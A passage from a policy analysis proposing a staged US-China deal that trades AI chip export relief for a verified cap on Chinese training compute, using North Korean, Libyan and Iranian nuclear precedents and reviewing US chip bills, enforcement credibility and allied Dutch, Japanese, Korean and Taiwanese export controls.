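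These complaints were plainly exaggerated when it came to sanctions. Gaddafi wanted more than sanctions relief, including security guarantees, and his officials later spoke of promised military and civilian nuclear cooperation. But the American and British governments made few public promises, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this Libya was offered and how much it only hoped for.

By then Libya had little left to withhold. In November 2009 it stopped a flight that was due to take its last 5.2 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to Russia. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told the American ambassador that Libya was "fed up" with the pace of relations and wanted the United States to reaffirm its commitment, according to *Libyans Seek Renewed Commitment From U.S.* (U.S. Embassy Tripoli, 2009). The uranium left a month later. Saif also asked about the centrifuges. American officials replied that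 they had been destroyed and could not be returned in their original form, according to Lewis's *On Spinning Libyan Centrifuges*.

### What other governments saw in 2011

In March 2011, during Libya's civil war, NATO countries began bombing Gaddafi's forces under a UN resolution to protect civilians. Within days, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had persuaded Libya to disarm so that it could attack the country later. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, also held Libya up as a warning against surrendering a nuclear programme. When Bolton, by then national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, North Korea reacted furiously.

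Those statements do not prove that 2011 changed anyone's policy. North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, and both governments had reasons to justify what they were already doing. Libya's programme was years from producing a bomb, so keeping it might not have deterred NATO. Still, the case made it much harder to ask any government to give up its main protection first and then rely on goodwill.

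### Comparing the three sequences

| | North Korea, 1994 | North Korea, 2007 | Libya, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the disarming side reverse its step? | Yes, within months | Yes, with more work | No, for most nuclear equipment |
| First exchange | Freeze of five sites for a first 50,000 tons of oil | Shutdown of Yongbyon for 50,000 tons of oil | Tons of equipment removed before the United States eased sanctions |
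| Verification | Constant at frozen sites; past production left for later | Inspectors at Yongbyon; no agreed way to check the declaration | Broad access from the start |
| Hidden activity | Uranium enrichment, exposed in 2002 | Declaration never fully checked | Undeclared chemical weapons, revealed in 2011 |

Libya's order of steps produced the most disarmament, and the fastest. Libya could accept that order because it had little to lose. The IAEA found no evidence that Libya had begun building a weapon from the designs it had bought, and much of its equipment was not in use. Chinese AI companies use their chips every day, so Beijing would not ship the chips abroad and wait for relief.

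Even Libya did not disclose everything. In September 2004 a senior American official called verification "essentially complete", but seven years later a new Libyan government reported two chemical weapons stockpiles that Gaddafi had never declared. Good cooperation at known sites is therefore weak evidence about what exists elsewhere in a country, and a schedule should make larger rewards depend on a wider search.

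### A four-stage schedule for chips

A compute deal could begin with small parallel steps, like the 2007 plan, while fixing the quantities and checks in advance. The schedule below assumes a cap of 10²⁶ operations on any Chinese training run. The dates and quantities are illustrative, and the relief follows the order suggested earlier, from rented compute to chipmaking tools. If the cap also applied to the United States, American companies would make matching declarations and admit inspectors too.

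| Stage | Chinese act | Check | US instalment | US loss if China defects | China's loss if the US defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Months 1–3 | The ten companies cleared to buy H200s list all their AI chips and preserve their training records | Comparison with sellers' records; cloud providers' meters | Three-month licences to rent 30,000 H100-equivalents at named sites abroad | At most three months of use, about 9 × 10²⁵ operations | Some information about its companies' chips |
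| 2. Months 4–9 | Those companies keep to the cap and admit inspectors | Random chip counts; audits of large runs | Rental licences renewed; 500,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory a quarter | Also a quarter's memory, enough for about 62,500 H100-equivalents | Larger runs it postponed; knowledge of its data centres |
| 3. Months 10–18 | The government extends the cap nationwide, declares all AI chips and opens its chip factories | Comparison of wafers, memory and finished chips; visits to undeclared sites | Also 50,000 B30As, a reduced Blackwell chip, a quarter | Also about 100,000 H100-equivalents a quarter | Knowledge of its factories' output and weaknesses |
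| 4. From month 19, with no end date | China keeps the cap and the inspections | All earlier checks, with a yearly review | Foundry orders licensed each quarter; later, some older chipmaking tools | A quarter's foundry output; the tools for good | Cancelled orders and support, after SMIC has lost work |

The first instalment would offer Beijing modest but immediate relief, equal to about 3% of the compute that Chinese companies were renting before the November 2026 rule. If one company took all of it and broke its promise on the first day, 30,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would still supply slightly too little compute in three months for a forbidden run, though the company could add chips from elsewhere.

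China's early disclosures are harder to keep small, because Washington could use a list of chips to find smugglers and tighten its controls. China could hand over an encrypted list at the start and unlock parts of it at each later stage, as researchers have proposed for North Korea's nuclear sites. The encrypted list would prevent China from changing its account later, which addresses the IAEA's problem with lost evidence, and it would reveal little if the deal failed early.

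Stage 3 is the most dangerous for both governments. China would be exposing its factories, and the United States would be adding about 162,500 H100-equivalents a quarter to China's computing power, or nearly 6% of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated China could use before the November rule. Neither government could undo its step. Beijing might reasonably refuse to open every factory at once. Negotiators could then divide the stage, perhaps starting with the companies that package finished chips. The United States would release a stated share of the B30As for each factory opened, so the two sides would not have to argue about how many chips China had earned by completing 80% of the work.

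The deal should also count an American instalment as delivered once Washington has issued a valid licence and the chips are available to buy. Otherwise Beijing could hold up imports, as it has with the H200, and then accuse Washington of late delivery. Washington's task would be easier than KEDO's in one respect, because Chinese customers would pay for the chips and the administration would not need to ask Congress for money every year.

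If one side is late with a step, the other should delay only the matching step. Inspections and the cap would continue while the two governments argued about a shipment. If inspectors confirmed a run above the cap, the United States would stop all deliveries, but it should offer a way to resume them. Otherwise, inspections could end entirely, as they had in North Korea by 2003.

Stage 4 has no final reward, so China would still have quarterly foundry orders and memory deliveries to lose. Chipmaking tools give Washington less leverage because they keep working after the seller leaves, so it should release only a few at a time.

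### Where the comparison fails

North Korea and Libya were poor or isolated countries facing a much stronger power. KEDO's oil covered perhaps 45% of North Korea's yearly need for heavy fuel oil, according to a consultant's estimate cited by Jones. China can retaliate by withholding rare earths and could survive without any of the relief on offer, so Washington would have far less power to dictate the order of steps.

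Neither North Korea nor Libya was building a substitute for what the other side offered. North Korea's secret programme replaced the plutonium it had given up, while China is openly trying to replace American chips. Washington therefore loses more by waiting. A reactor promised for 2003 would still have been valuable to North Korea in 2010, but a B30A promised for 2030 might be worth little to China. This is why the schedule above reaches its third stage within a year, although trust and inspection may not develop that quickly.

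Chips are also a more dangerous form of relief than the oil sent to North Korea. State Department officials were not very worried that North Korea might have misused about 5% of the oil, because heavy fuel oil has few uses besides heating and generating electricity. China, however, could use the chips for the training that the deal forbids. American negotiators in 1994 could accept the risk of supplying oil before the hardest checks were done, but each shipment of chips would add to what inspectors have to watch.

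A violation of compute limits would also leave less time to respond. North Korea needed about six months to turn its stored fuel into several bombs, and its expulsion of the inspectors was publicly known. A company with 32,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days without announcing it. Once the company had copied the finished model, stopping the next chip delivery would punish the violation but not undo it.

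## Whether each side could trust the other's promise

A schedule of small steps works only if each government expects the next step to happen. Beijing would have to believe that Washington will keep issuing licences after a change of president, commerce secretary or majority in Congress. Washington would have to believe that Beijing will enforce a limit on its own companies, including at sites that inspectors have not visited.

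### What an American president can promise

Export relief rests mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the president control exports and leaves most of the details to the Commerce Department. The department can revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice. In May 2024, it revoked licences that had allowed Intel and Qualcomm to supply Huawei with chips for laptops and phones. The act also exempts such decisions from most court review, so neither Nvidia nor a Chinese buyer could easily challenge one.

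The president could promise export relief in a joint statement, which has no legal force, or in an executive agreement, which he can sign without Congress and a successor can abandon. A treaty would be the hardest to get because it needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. That support would also make it the hardest to abandon, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump did with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

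Congress can break the promise too. The Constitution gives it power over foreign commerce, so it can forbid exports that a president has agreed to allow. To do so, it needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

### The chip bills

Congress is close to using that power. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, and that his was the last approval they needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Trump could veto this one, but Congress overrode his December 2020 veto of an earlier defence bill.

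| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China | Dropped from the defence act of December 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block other advanced-chip licences; restrict remote access | In the planned defence bill |
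| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or stock checks for exported AI chips | In the planned defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking tools | In the planned defence bill, with softer rules on servicing |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department require licences for renting chips over a network | Passed by the House in January 2026; AI OVERWATCH now covers the same subject |

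The AI OVERWATCH Act matters most for a compute deal. Its Senate sponsor, Jim Banks, says it writes Trump's own restrictions into law (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). Trump could then no longer trade those restrictions away unless the final text let him waive them. The 18-month ban would presumably cover the B30A, the reduced Blackwell chip. If the two governments signed a deal in February 2027, the illustrative schedule in the previous section would reach its B30A stage that November. A ban that began in December 2026 would last until June 2028, close to the end of that stage.

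The bill could also end export licences that Washington has already granted. According to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a summary of the Senate bill as introduced, the bill would terminate existing licences for countries of concern. PolicyRisk describes the House bill in the same way. The final text had not appeared by 4 December. If it includes that provision, the ten Chinese companies approved to buy H200s would lose their approvals.

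The 30-day window for chip licences copies the process Congress has used to review foreign arms sales since 1976, as FDD Action explained in January. To block a licence, both houses would have to pass a resolution of disapproval, which the president could veto. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way, and Trump vetoed three such resolutions in 2019. The window would therefore delay sales more than prevent them, though a deal with quarterly deliveries might have to go through it every quarter. FDD Action also described a condition in the Senate version, similar to the GAIN AI Act, that would require Commerce to certify that sales to China would not reduce the supply of chips to American customers. A promise to deliver a fixed number of chips would then depend on the state of the American market.

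A year ago the White House helped Nvidia get the GAIN AI Act removed from the defence bill. Trump's influence still looked strong in October 2026, when OpenAI stopped pressing for strict controls and a lobbyist said there was "no appetite to challenge the president at this moment" (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*). Scott's endorsement came six weeks later, after his party's election defeat and a scandal over smuggled chips.

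### What the Democratic victory changes

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and will take control in January 2027. They will then choose the committee chairs, decide which bills get a vote, and be able to summon officials to explain any export relief. But they will be far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto on their own.

Democratic leaders have been more hostile to chip sales than the president. Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference to press Trump on the subject the day before Xi's visit in September (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)). Warren backs all three bills and, according to Faisal, summed up part of their purpose as "Don't send chips to China". At the Senate hearing on 3 December, she asked why the government had let Nvidia raise its profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix's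 *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026)).

A sale tied to a verified compute limit would address part of that criticism, since the H20 and H200 arrangements brought in money but didn't limit compute. But Trump would need Democratic votes for any law that protected the relief, and Democrats would be reluctant to help a president they accuse of favouring Nvidia. Beijing also has to consider that Trump leaves office in January 2029. A deal signed in February 2027 would reach its open-ended fourth stage in August 2028, less than six months before a new president could cancel it.

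### Who speaks for the administration

Trump's officials disagree about chip exports. BIS acknowledged in November that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the remote-access rule and directed BIS to issue it. Rhodium Group calls the episode a "Commerce coup" by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, had defended chip sales to China.

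The same split appeared in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspected of helping restricted Nvidia chips reach China. Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that the Commerce and Justice Departments say they began investigating in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and later inspected the company. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

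Commerce then paused its inquiry, and accounts differ on why. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a *New York Times* report that connects the pause to Nvidia's intervention. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes it to the Justice Department, which was running a criminal investigation, and adds that no charges had been reported by 11 November. Both explanations could be true. Rhodium report that Commerce put off blacklisting Megaspeed for months while Bessent and others pressed it to act. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List on 23 November, after leaks about an undisclosed relationship between Jensen Huang and Megaspeed's former chief executive had become a national scandal.

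Huang resigned from Nvidia at the board's request but was back as chief executive by the hearing on 3 December. He told senators that Trump had phoned him twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Lutnick has backed out of testifying about Nvidia (Bragg, 2026, *GOP senator floats Lutnick subpoena after he backs out of testimony*). The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena to be used if he misses a hearing on 17 December, according to *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026).

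Beijing's practical problem is that Bessent leads the AI talks while Lutnick's Commerce Department issues the licences. Either man could undermine the other's promises, and Trump might side with whichever spoke to him last. If a supplier's lawyer or a domestic scandal can also affect when Commerce acts on evidence, Beijing has reason to want findings on Chinese compliance to come from inspectors outside the department.

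### How reversals lower the price

Suppose a deal promises China eight quarterly deliveries, each worth 10 to Beijing. If Beijing is certain that all eight will arrive, it should be willing to accept a limit whose harm it rates at up to 80. If it thinks there is a 5% chance before each delivery that Washington will end deliveries for good, the package is worth about 64. At 25%, it is worth about 27, so the United States could ask for only about a third as much restraint in return for the same chips as it could if Beijing were certain.

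The percentages are invented, but Beijing has many reasons to choose a high one. Within a year, Washington restricted the H20, licensed it, and then licensed the much better H200. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (August 2025) argued that taking 15% of Nvidia's revenue weakened the claim that the controls protected national security. It also pointed out that neither Biden nor Trump had explained how secure a lead the United States would need before it relaxed them. A Chinese official could reasonably ask what China would get in return for any concession.

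American allies have had a similar experience with AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models everywhere, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). A Chinese company that rented American chips could not expect better treatment.

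Washington's handling of the affiliates rule is some evidence that it can keep a promise. It suspended the rule for a year after the Busan meeting and kept it suspended, even while it tightened other controls. But that promise was narrow and easy to check, and China could have answered a breach by restoring its own rare-earth rules.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The closest precedent for exchanging economic relief for verified limits is the agreement Iran reached in July 2015 with the United States, five other powers and the European Union. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to roughly 6,100. It also agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% suitable for weapons, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. American officials estimated that these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to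 make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year.

Iran had to act first. The United States and the EU lifted their nuclear sanctions on 16 January 2016, the day the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps. Much of the American relief consisted of waivers that the president had to keep renewing, because Congress had written many of the sanctions into law but allowed the president to suspend them for a few months at a time.

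Congress had also passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act in May 2015, by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate. The act stopped the president from waiving those sanctions while Congress reviewed the deal, and it let Congress forbid the relief by joint resolution. In September, 58 senators voted to move to a final vote on such a resolution, two short of the 60 needed, so the deal survived even though most senators opposed it. Forty-seven Republican senators had already written to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen".

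The snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal covered Iranian cheating. Any participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not block their return. The deal had no equivalent penalty for the United States. If Washington restored its own sanctions, Iran's remedy was to stop keeping its commitments.

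Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, when the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the limits. He objected mostly to what the deal left out, such as missiles and Iran's regional allies, and to limits that would expire. The Treasury revoked licences for Airbus and Boeing to sell IranAir 180 aircraft, of which Airbus had delivered three. Iran kept to the main limits for another year while European governments tried to preserve its trade, but large European companies left rather than risk losing access to the American market. Iran then exceeded the limits in stages, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

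Britain, France and Germany triggered the Iran nuclear deal's snapback clause in August 2025, and UN sanctions returned the next month despite Russian and Chinese objections. The clause worked as written against Iran, but the United States had left the deal seven years earlier without facing any agreed penalty.

The Iran nuclear agreement had good verification but ended over other disputes. A dispute over Taiwan or tariffs could likewise end a compute deal even if Chinese companies kept to the cap. A snapback procedure would also serve a different purpose in this deal. The United States can already restore its export controls whenever it likes, so China would gain a promise that Washington will first give notice, present evidence and wait. Beijing is better placed than Tehran in one respect, because it can hurt the United States if Washington withdraws.

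### China's record

American doubts about China begin with smuggling. Huang told the Senate that he believes computers containing Nvidia's chips are reaching China illegally. In December 2025, US prosecutors said they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Other routes have been legal. Pao reports that Aivres, a server maker owned by blacklisted Inspur, could ship Blackwell computers to Southeast Asia because Aivres itself was not on the Entity List.

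These cases show that Chinese companies badly want the chips and have found ways to get them. They do not show Beijing breaking a promise, because China never agreed to enforce American export controls. Under a deal, China would have agreed to a limit, and it can control its largest AI companies when it wants to. It told them to stop ordering one Nvidia chip in 2025 and rationed another in 2026. But it might be less strict about a limit it had accepted reluctantly.

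Its record on earlier commitments is mixed:

- In September 2015, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its companies. The security firm FireEye saw fewer Chinese intrusions by 2016, although the decline had begun before the agreement. In 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China was well outside its terms.
- In January 2020, China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. It bought less than 60% of the promised total. The pandemic and the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX explain part of the shortfall.
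- Since 2025, Washington has complained repeatedly that China is delivering fewer rare earths than it promised. But China has kept its October 2025 controls suspended, as it said it would.

Washington could check the commitment that China has kept most clearly by reading a published notice, and could restore the affiliates rule if China broke it. The hacking agreement had no inspectors and no agreed penalty. These are only a few cases, and officials on each side dispute who broke their word first, but they suggest that a compute limit should not rest on a general pledge.

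China's political system would make its promise more durable than an American one, but also harder to check. Xi faces no term limit, and no legislature will overrule him. However, no opposition party, independent court or free press is likely to reveal a secret training run, and an engineer who reported one would take a serious risk. To break the deal, a US president would have to publish a rule or refuse a licence, and Beijing would find out at once.

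### What China could withhold

If Washington broke its promise, China's strongest reply would be to stop licensing rare earth exports. China refines about 90% of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May 2025 for lack of magnets, after China imposed export controls that April. Chinese officials can also adjust the pressure during a dispute by delaying individual licences, without announcing a new policy.

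The Trump administration takes the threat of Chinese retaliation seriously. It withdrew controls in exchange for minerals twice in 2025, and officials prepared for retaliation after the November 2026 rule (Hindustan Times, *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*, 2026). Congress seems less worried. Beijing denounced the three chip bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026), but they moved ahead anyway.

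China's leverage will probably weaken as other suppliers grow. In July 2025 the US Defense Department took a stake in MP Materials, which owns the only working US rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. The company plans to open a large magnet factory in 2028. Replacing Chinese supplies of the heavier rare earths, which magnets need to work at high temperatures, will take longer.

China's threat to cut off rare earths would make it riskier for Washington to break a compute deal. The threat also has a serious drawback. China could use it whether or not it had kept its own promise, which would make it riskier for Washington to punish China for breaking the deal. If inspectors confirmed a forbidden training run and Washington stopped chip deliveries, Beijing could respond by stopping magnet exports. American officials would know this when they decided how to treat the finding.

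### Possible remedies

| Remedy | Problem it solves | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Chips before the limit | Washington withholds relief after China has complied | China keeps the chips and ignores the limit |
| Small instalments | One broken promise costs the other side a great deal | A new government can still stop the next instalment |
| Legislation | A later president cancels the relief | Congress may refuse to pass it, or repeal it |
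| Deposits | The side that complied loses money when the other stops | Someone has to decide who broke the deal |
| Reciprocal penalties | Either side leaves for unrelated reasons | Fear of retaliation may prevent a justified penalty |

In the example with eight deliveries and a 25% risk each quarter, Beijing would value the package at 60 if everything arrived in the first quarter, 27 if it arrived in equal parts, and 8 if it all came at the end. China would concede the most for early delivery, but Washington would then have to trust Beijing for the rest of the deal. Equal instalments are a reasonable compromise. Issuing each licence a quarter ahead would give Chinese buyers earlier notice if Washington stopped granting them, although Commerce could still revoke licences it had already issued.

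Legislation is the most direct way to protect the deal from a new president. A law could require Commerce to issue specified licences unless inspectors reported a breach, and a later president would then have to persuade Congress to change it. Congress should have to vote in favour of the deal. Under the 2015 review act, it had to decide only whether to block the Iran nuclear agreement, so the agreement's opponents never had to take responsibility for it. But Congress can be slow to reward compliance. A 1974 law tied normal trade with the Soviet Union to free emigration, and Congress did not lift the restriction on Russia until 2012, although presidents had found Russia in compliance since 1994. With three bills restricting chip sales about to pass, a law guaranteeing those sales looks unachievable for now.

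If a third party holds a deposit, it can be paid out without relying on the next president's goodwill. In January 1981, the United States placed almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets in an Algerian-controlled account at the Bank of England, to be paid out once Iran had released its American hostages. President Carter made that agreement on his last full day in office, and President Reagan honoured it. A later deposit was less secure. In 2023, the United States let $6 billion of Iranian money move to Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange, but after Hamas attacked Israel that October, it agreed with Qatar to withhold the money.

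In a compute deal, each side could deposit money that it would forfeit if a neutral panel found it had broken its promise. If China received 20 whenever Washington stopped deliveries without cause, the package in the example would be worth 45 to Beijing instead of 27. Congress would probably have to appropriate the money for Washington's deposit. Chips would be a poor substitute for money because moving them from a foreign warehouse to a Chinese buyer would still require an American licence.

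Reciprocal penalties are the only remedy the two governments have already used with each other. Both governments could extend the Busan arrangement by suspending China's October 2025 mineral controls for as long as the chip relief continued. If this reduced the risk of an American withdrawal from 25% to 5% a quarter, the package would be worth 64 to Beijing, more than it would be with the deposit. To keep China from using minerals to escape punishment, the deal could forbid it to restore those controls when penalized for a breach that inspectors had confirmed. Beijing might ignore that clause, so the United States would also want a stockpile of magnets large enough to last through a dispute. But a larger stockpile would make it harder for Beijing to use rare earths to hold Washington to its promise.

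## Which allies must agree to relief

The Dutch government decides whether ASML may ship a lithography machine to China, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not change that. Companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make much of what the United States might offer. Some of those governments could refuse to allow exports that the two presidents had agreed on.

| Relief | Main suppliers | Permission needed besides Washington's |
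|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon and Canon (Japan) | The Hague's or Tokyo's |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Tokyo's for listed Japanese tools; none for tools shipped from the US |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | Probably none, unless Seoul adds a rule |
| Foundry orders | TSMC (Taiwan) | Taipei's for Huawei and other listed companies |
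| Finished Nvidia chips | Nvidia (US), with TSMC as manufacturer | None in practice |

### How American rules reach foreign goods

US export rules can cover a foreign product because of its American content. For most goods bound for China, the rules apply when controlled American parts and software make up more than 25% of the product's value. A $50 million Dutch machine with $10 million of such parts, or 20%, would not be covered. BIS can lower this "de minimis" threshold to zero for particular products, so that even one controlled part brings them under the rules.

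The foreign direct product rule depends on whether a company used American technology or equipment to make the product, regardless of value. Nearly every advanced chipmaking tool relies on some American intellectual property, such as design software or measuring systems, according to Tom's Hardware. Washington can also block exports of American parts, such as the light sources that ASML makes in San Diego for its machines.

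These powers only let Washington withhold its own permission. A seller with an American licence may still need one from its own government, and US law gives BIS no authority over Dutch or Japanese officials. Washington would have to persuade them, and could press them with tariffs or favours, as it pressed them to restrict sales in the first place.

US export rules sometimes don't apply when an ally has its own controls. In October 2023, BIS set the US-content threshold at zero for certain lithography machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, unless the exporting country controlled the machine itself. This brought two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, under US licensing. In September 2024, the Netherlands added both to its own control list, and ASML began applying for licenses from the Dutch government instead of the US government. The Jordan Times reported that ASML called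 this a technical change and expected no effect on its financial outlook. When BIS extended its controls on foreign-made tools that December, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan.

Dutch law is now the main legal barrier to selling many of ASML's machines to China. For those machines, American relief would mostly mean no longer asking the Dutch government to block sales.

### The Dutch and Japanese rules

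Since 2019, the Dutch government has barred ASML from exporting its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China, according to The Independent's *Dutch semiconductor machine export restrictions to come into force in September*. When the United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, ASML could still freely sell the generation below, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines.

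Washington then asked Japan and the Netherlands to take similar steps, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023). It needed them because their companies could have replaced American suppliers. An analysis on JD Supra suggested that the American measures could have hurt China's chip industry for a decade, but that with Dutch and Japanese help China might have recovered within a couple of years. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it.

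On 8 March 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced plans for new chip export controls in a letter to parliament. She gave three aims: keeping Dutch goods out of military use, avoiding unwanted strategic dependence, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. CEPA, a think tank, thought these aims were almost a copy of American policy. She also wanted any further restrictions to be multilateral, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands Previews New Chip Export Controls; Expects to Publish Before Summer* (2023).

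The Dutch order took effect on 1 September 2023. It requires a licence to export certain advanced tools on national security grounds and names no country (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023). ASML took it to cover the NXT:2000i and later immersion machines (Internet Governance Project, *New Dutch semiconductor export controls, a global regime grows*, 2023). The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the ministry expected an initial 24 applications, then only about 20 a year. The order is based on Article 9 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which lets a member state control goods not on the common European list.

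When the Dutch government expanded its export controls on advanced chipmaking equipment in 2024, it said that officials would judge each application separately and that the measure was "not an export ban" (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). A Dutch minister could therefore approve more machines for China without changing the rules.

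Japan's trade ministry issued its export rules on 23 May 2023, and they took effect on 23 July. They cover 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including tools for cleaning, deposition, etching, lithography and testing, according to Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023). The ministry cited international peace and security as its reason, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The rules apply to every destination, but exports to 42 countries and territories follow a simpler procedure, while exports to China need individual permits.

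Japanese companies also make most of the world's advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that factories put on wafers before printing circuits. The 2023 rules mainly cover equipment, but in 2019 Tokyo tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea during a political dispute.

Both countries have let their companies keep servicing tools in Chinese factories, even models the companies might no longer be allowed to sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. This matters because China has imported hundreds of DUV immersion machines that need constant servicing from ASML (Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026)).

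### South Korea and Taiwan

Seoul has less formal control over relief on memory. BIS's December 2024 restriction used the foreign direct product rule to cover HBM made in South Korea, and Seoul did not adopt a matching rule at the time. South Korean law protects the methods for designing and making advanced memory more than it restricts sales of the finished product. If Washington lifted its restriction, Samsung and SK Hynix could probably start selling HBM to Chinese customers unless their government intervened.

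South Korea would have reason to cooperate. Its companies would gain customers, and Samsung and SK Hynix have memory factories in China that need American approval to bring in tools. The companies might be more reluctant than the government, because memory is scarce and they could prefer to keep supplying Nvidia.

Taiwan supported the American restrictions early, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own export control list. Taiwanese companies now need their government's approval to supply either one, so TSMC would need permission from both Taipei and Washington to take Huawei's orders. Taiwanese officials would have to consider whether the chips might help China's military, which threatens the island. Samsung is a possible alternative to TSMC, since it also runs a foundry and has made AI chips for the Chinese company Baidu.

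### The MATCH Act

American legislators want allied rules to be as strict as American ones. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders planned to attach to the annual defence bill, would do this for chipmaking tools. As introduced in April 2026, it would give diplomats 150 days to persuade allied governments to adopt matching controls. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for allies already taking concrete steps.

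If an ally did not comply, Washington would have to claim jurisdiction over its tools, restrict the use of essential American components in them, or both. The bill covers all DUV immersion machines, whatever their performance, and the tools that etch and fill the vertical connections in stacked memory. It would require officials to refuse licences to service tools in advanced Chinese factories. It exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, which would protect Samsung and SK Hynix.

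The bill would nearly rule out chipmaking tools as relief in a compute deal. Officials would have to refuse licences for the covered American tools throughout China, and ChinaTalk notes that no later administration could reverse this on its own. If an ally adopted matching controls and then materially weakened them, Washington would have to reimpose its own controls within 60 days of finding that the ally had done so. Even if all the governments coordinated the loosening, it would break these terms. The Act would expire after five years, so without new legislation a president could not offer the tools until about the end of 2031.

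The final terms may differ. The White House opposed the bills in August, according to Semafor. Faisal reports that negotiators later replaced the servicing ban with a requirement for American permission. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the proposal was too broad and might be delayed until the new year.

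The Dutch objections are partly commercial. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. But the government has mostly argued about who should decide. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and planned to raise it at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Reuters, cited in Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies must agree on controls together.

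### Pax Silica

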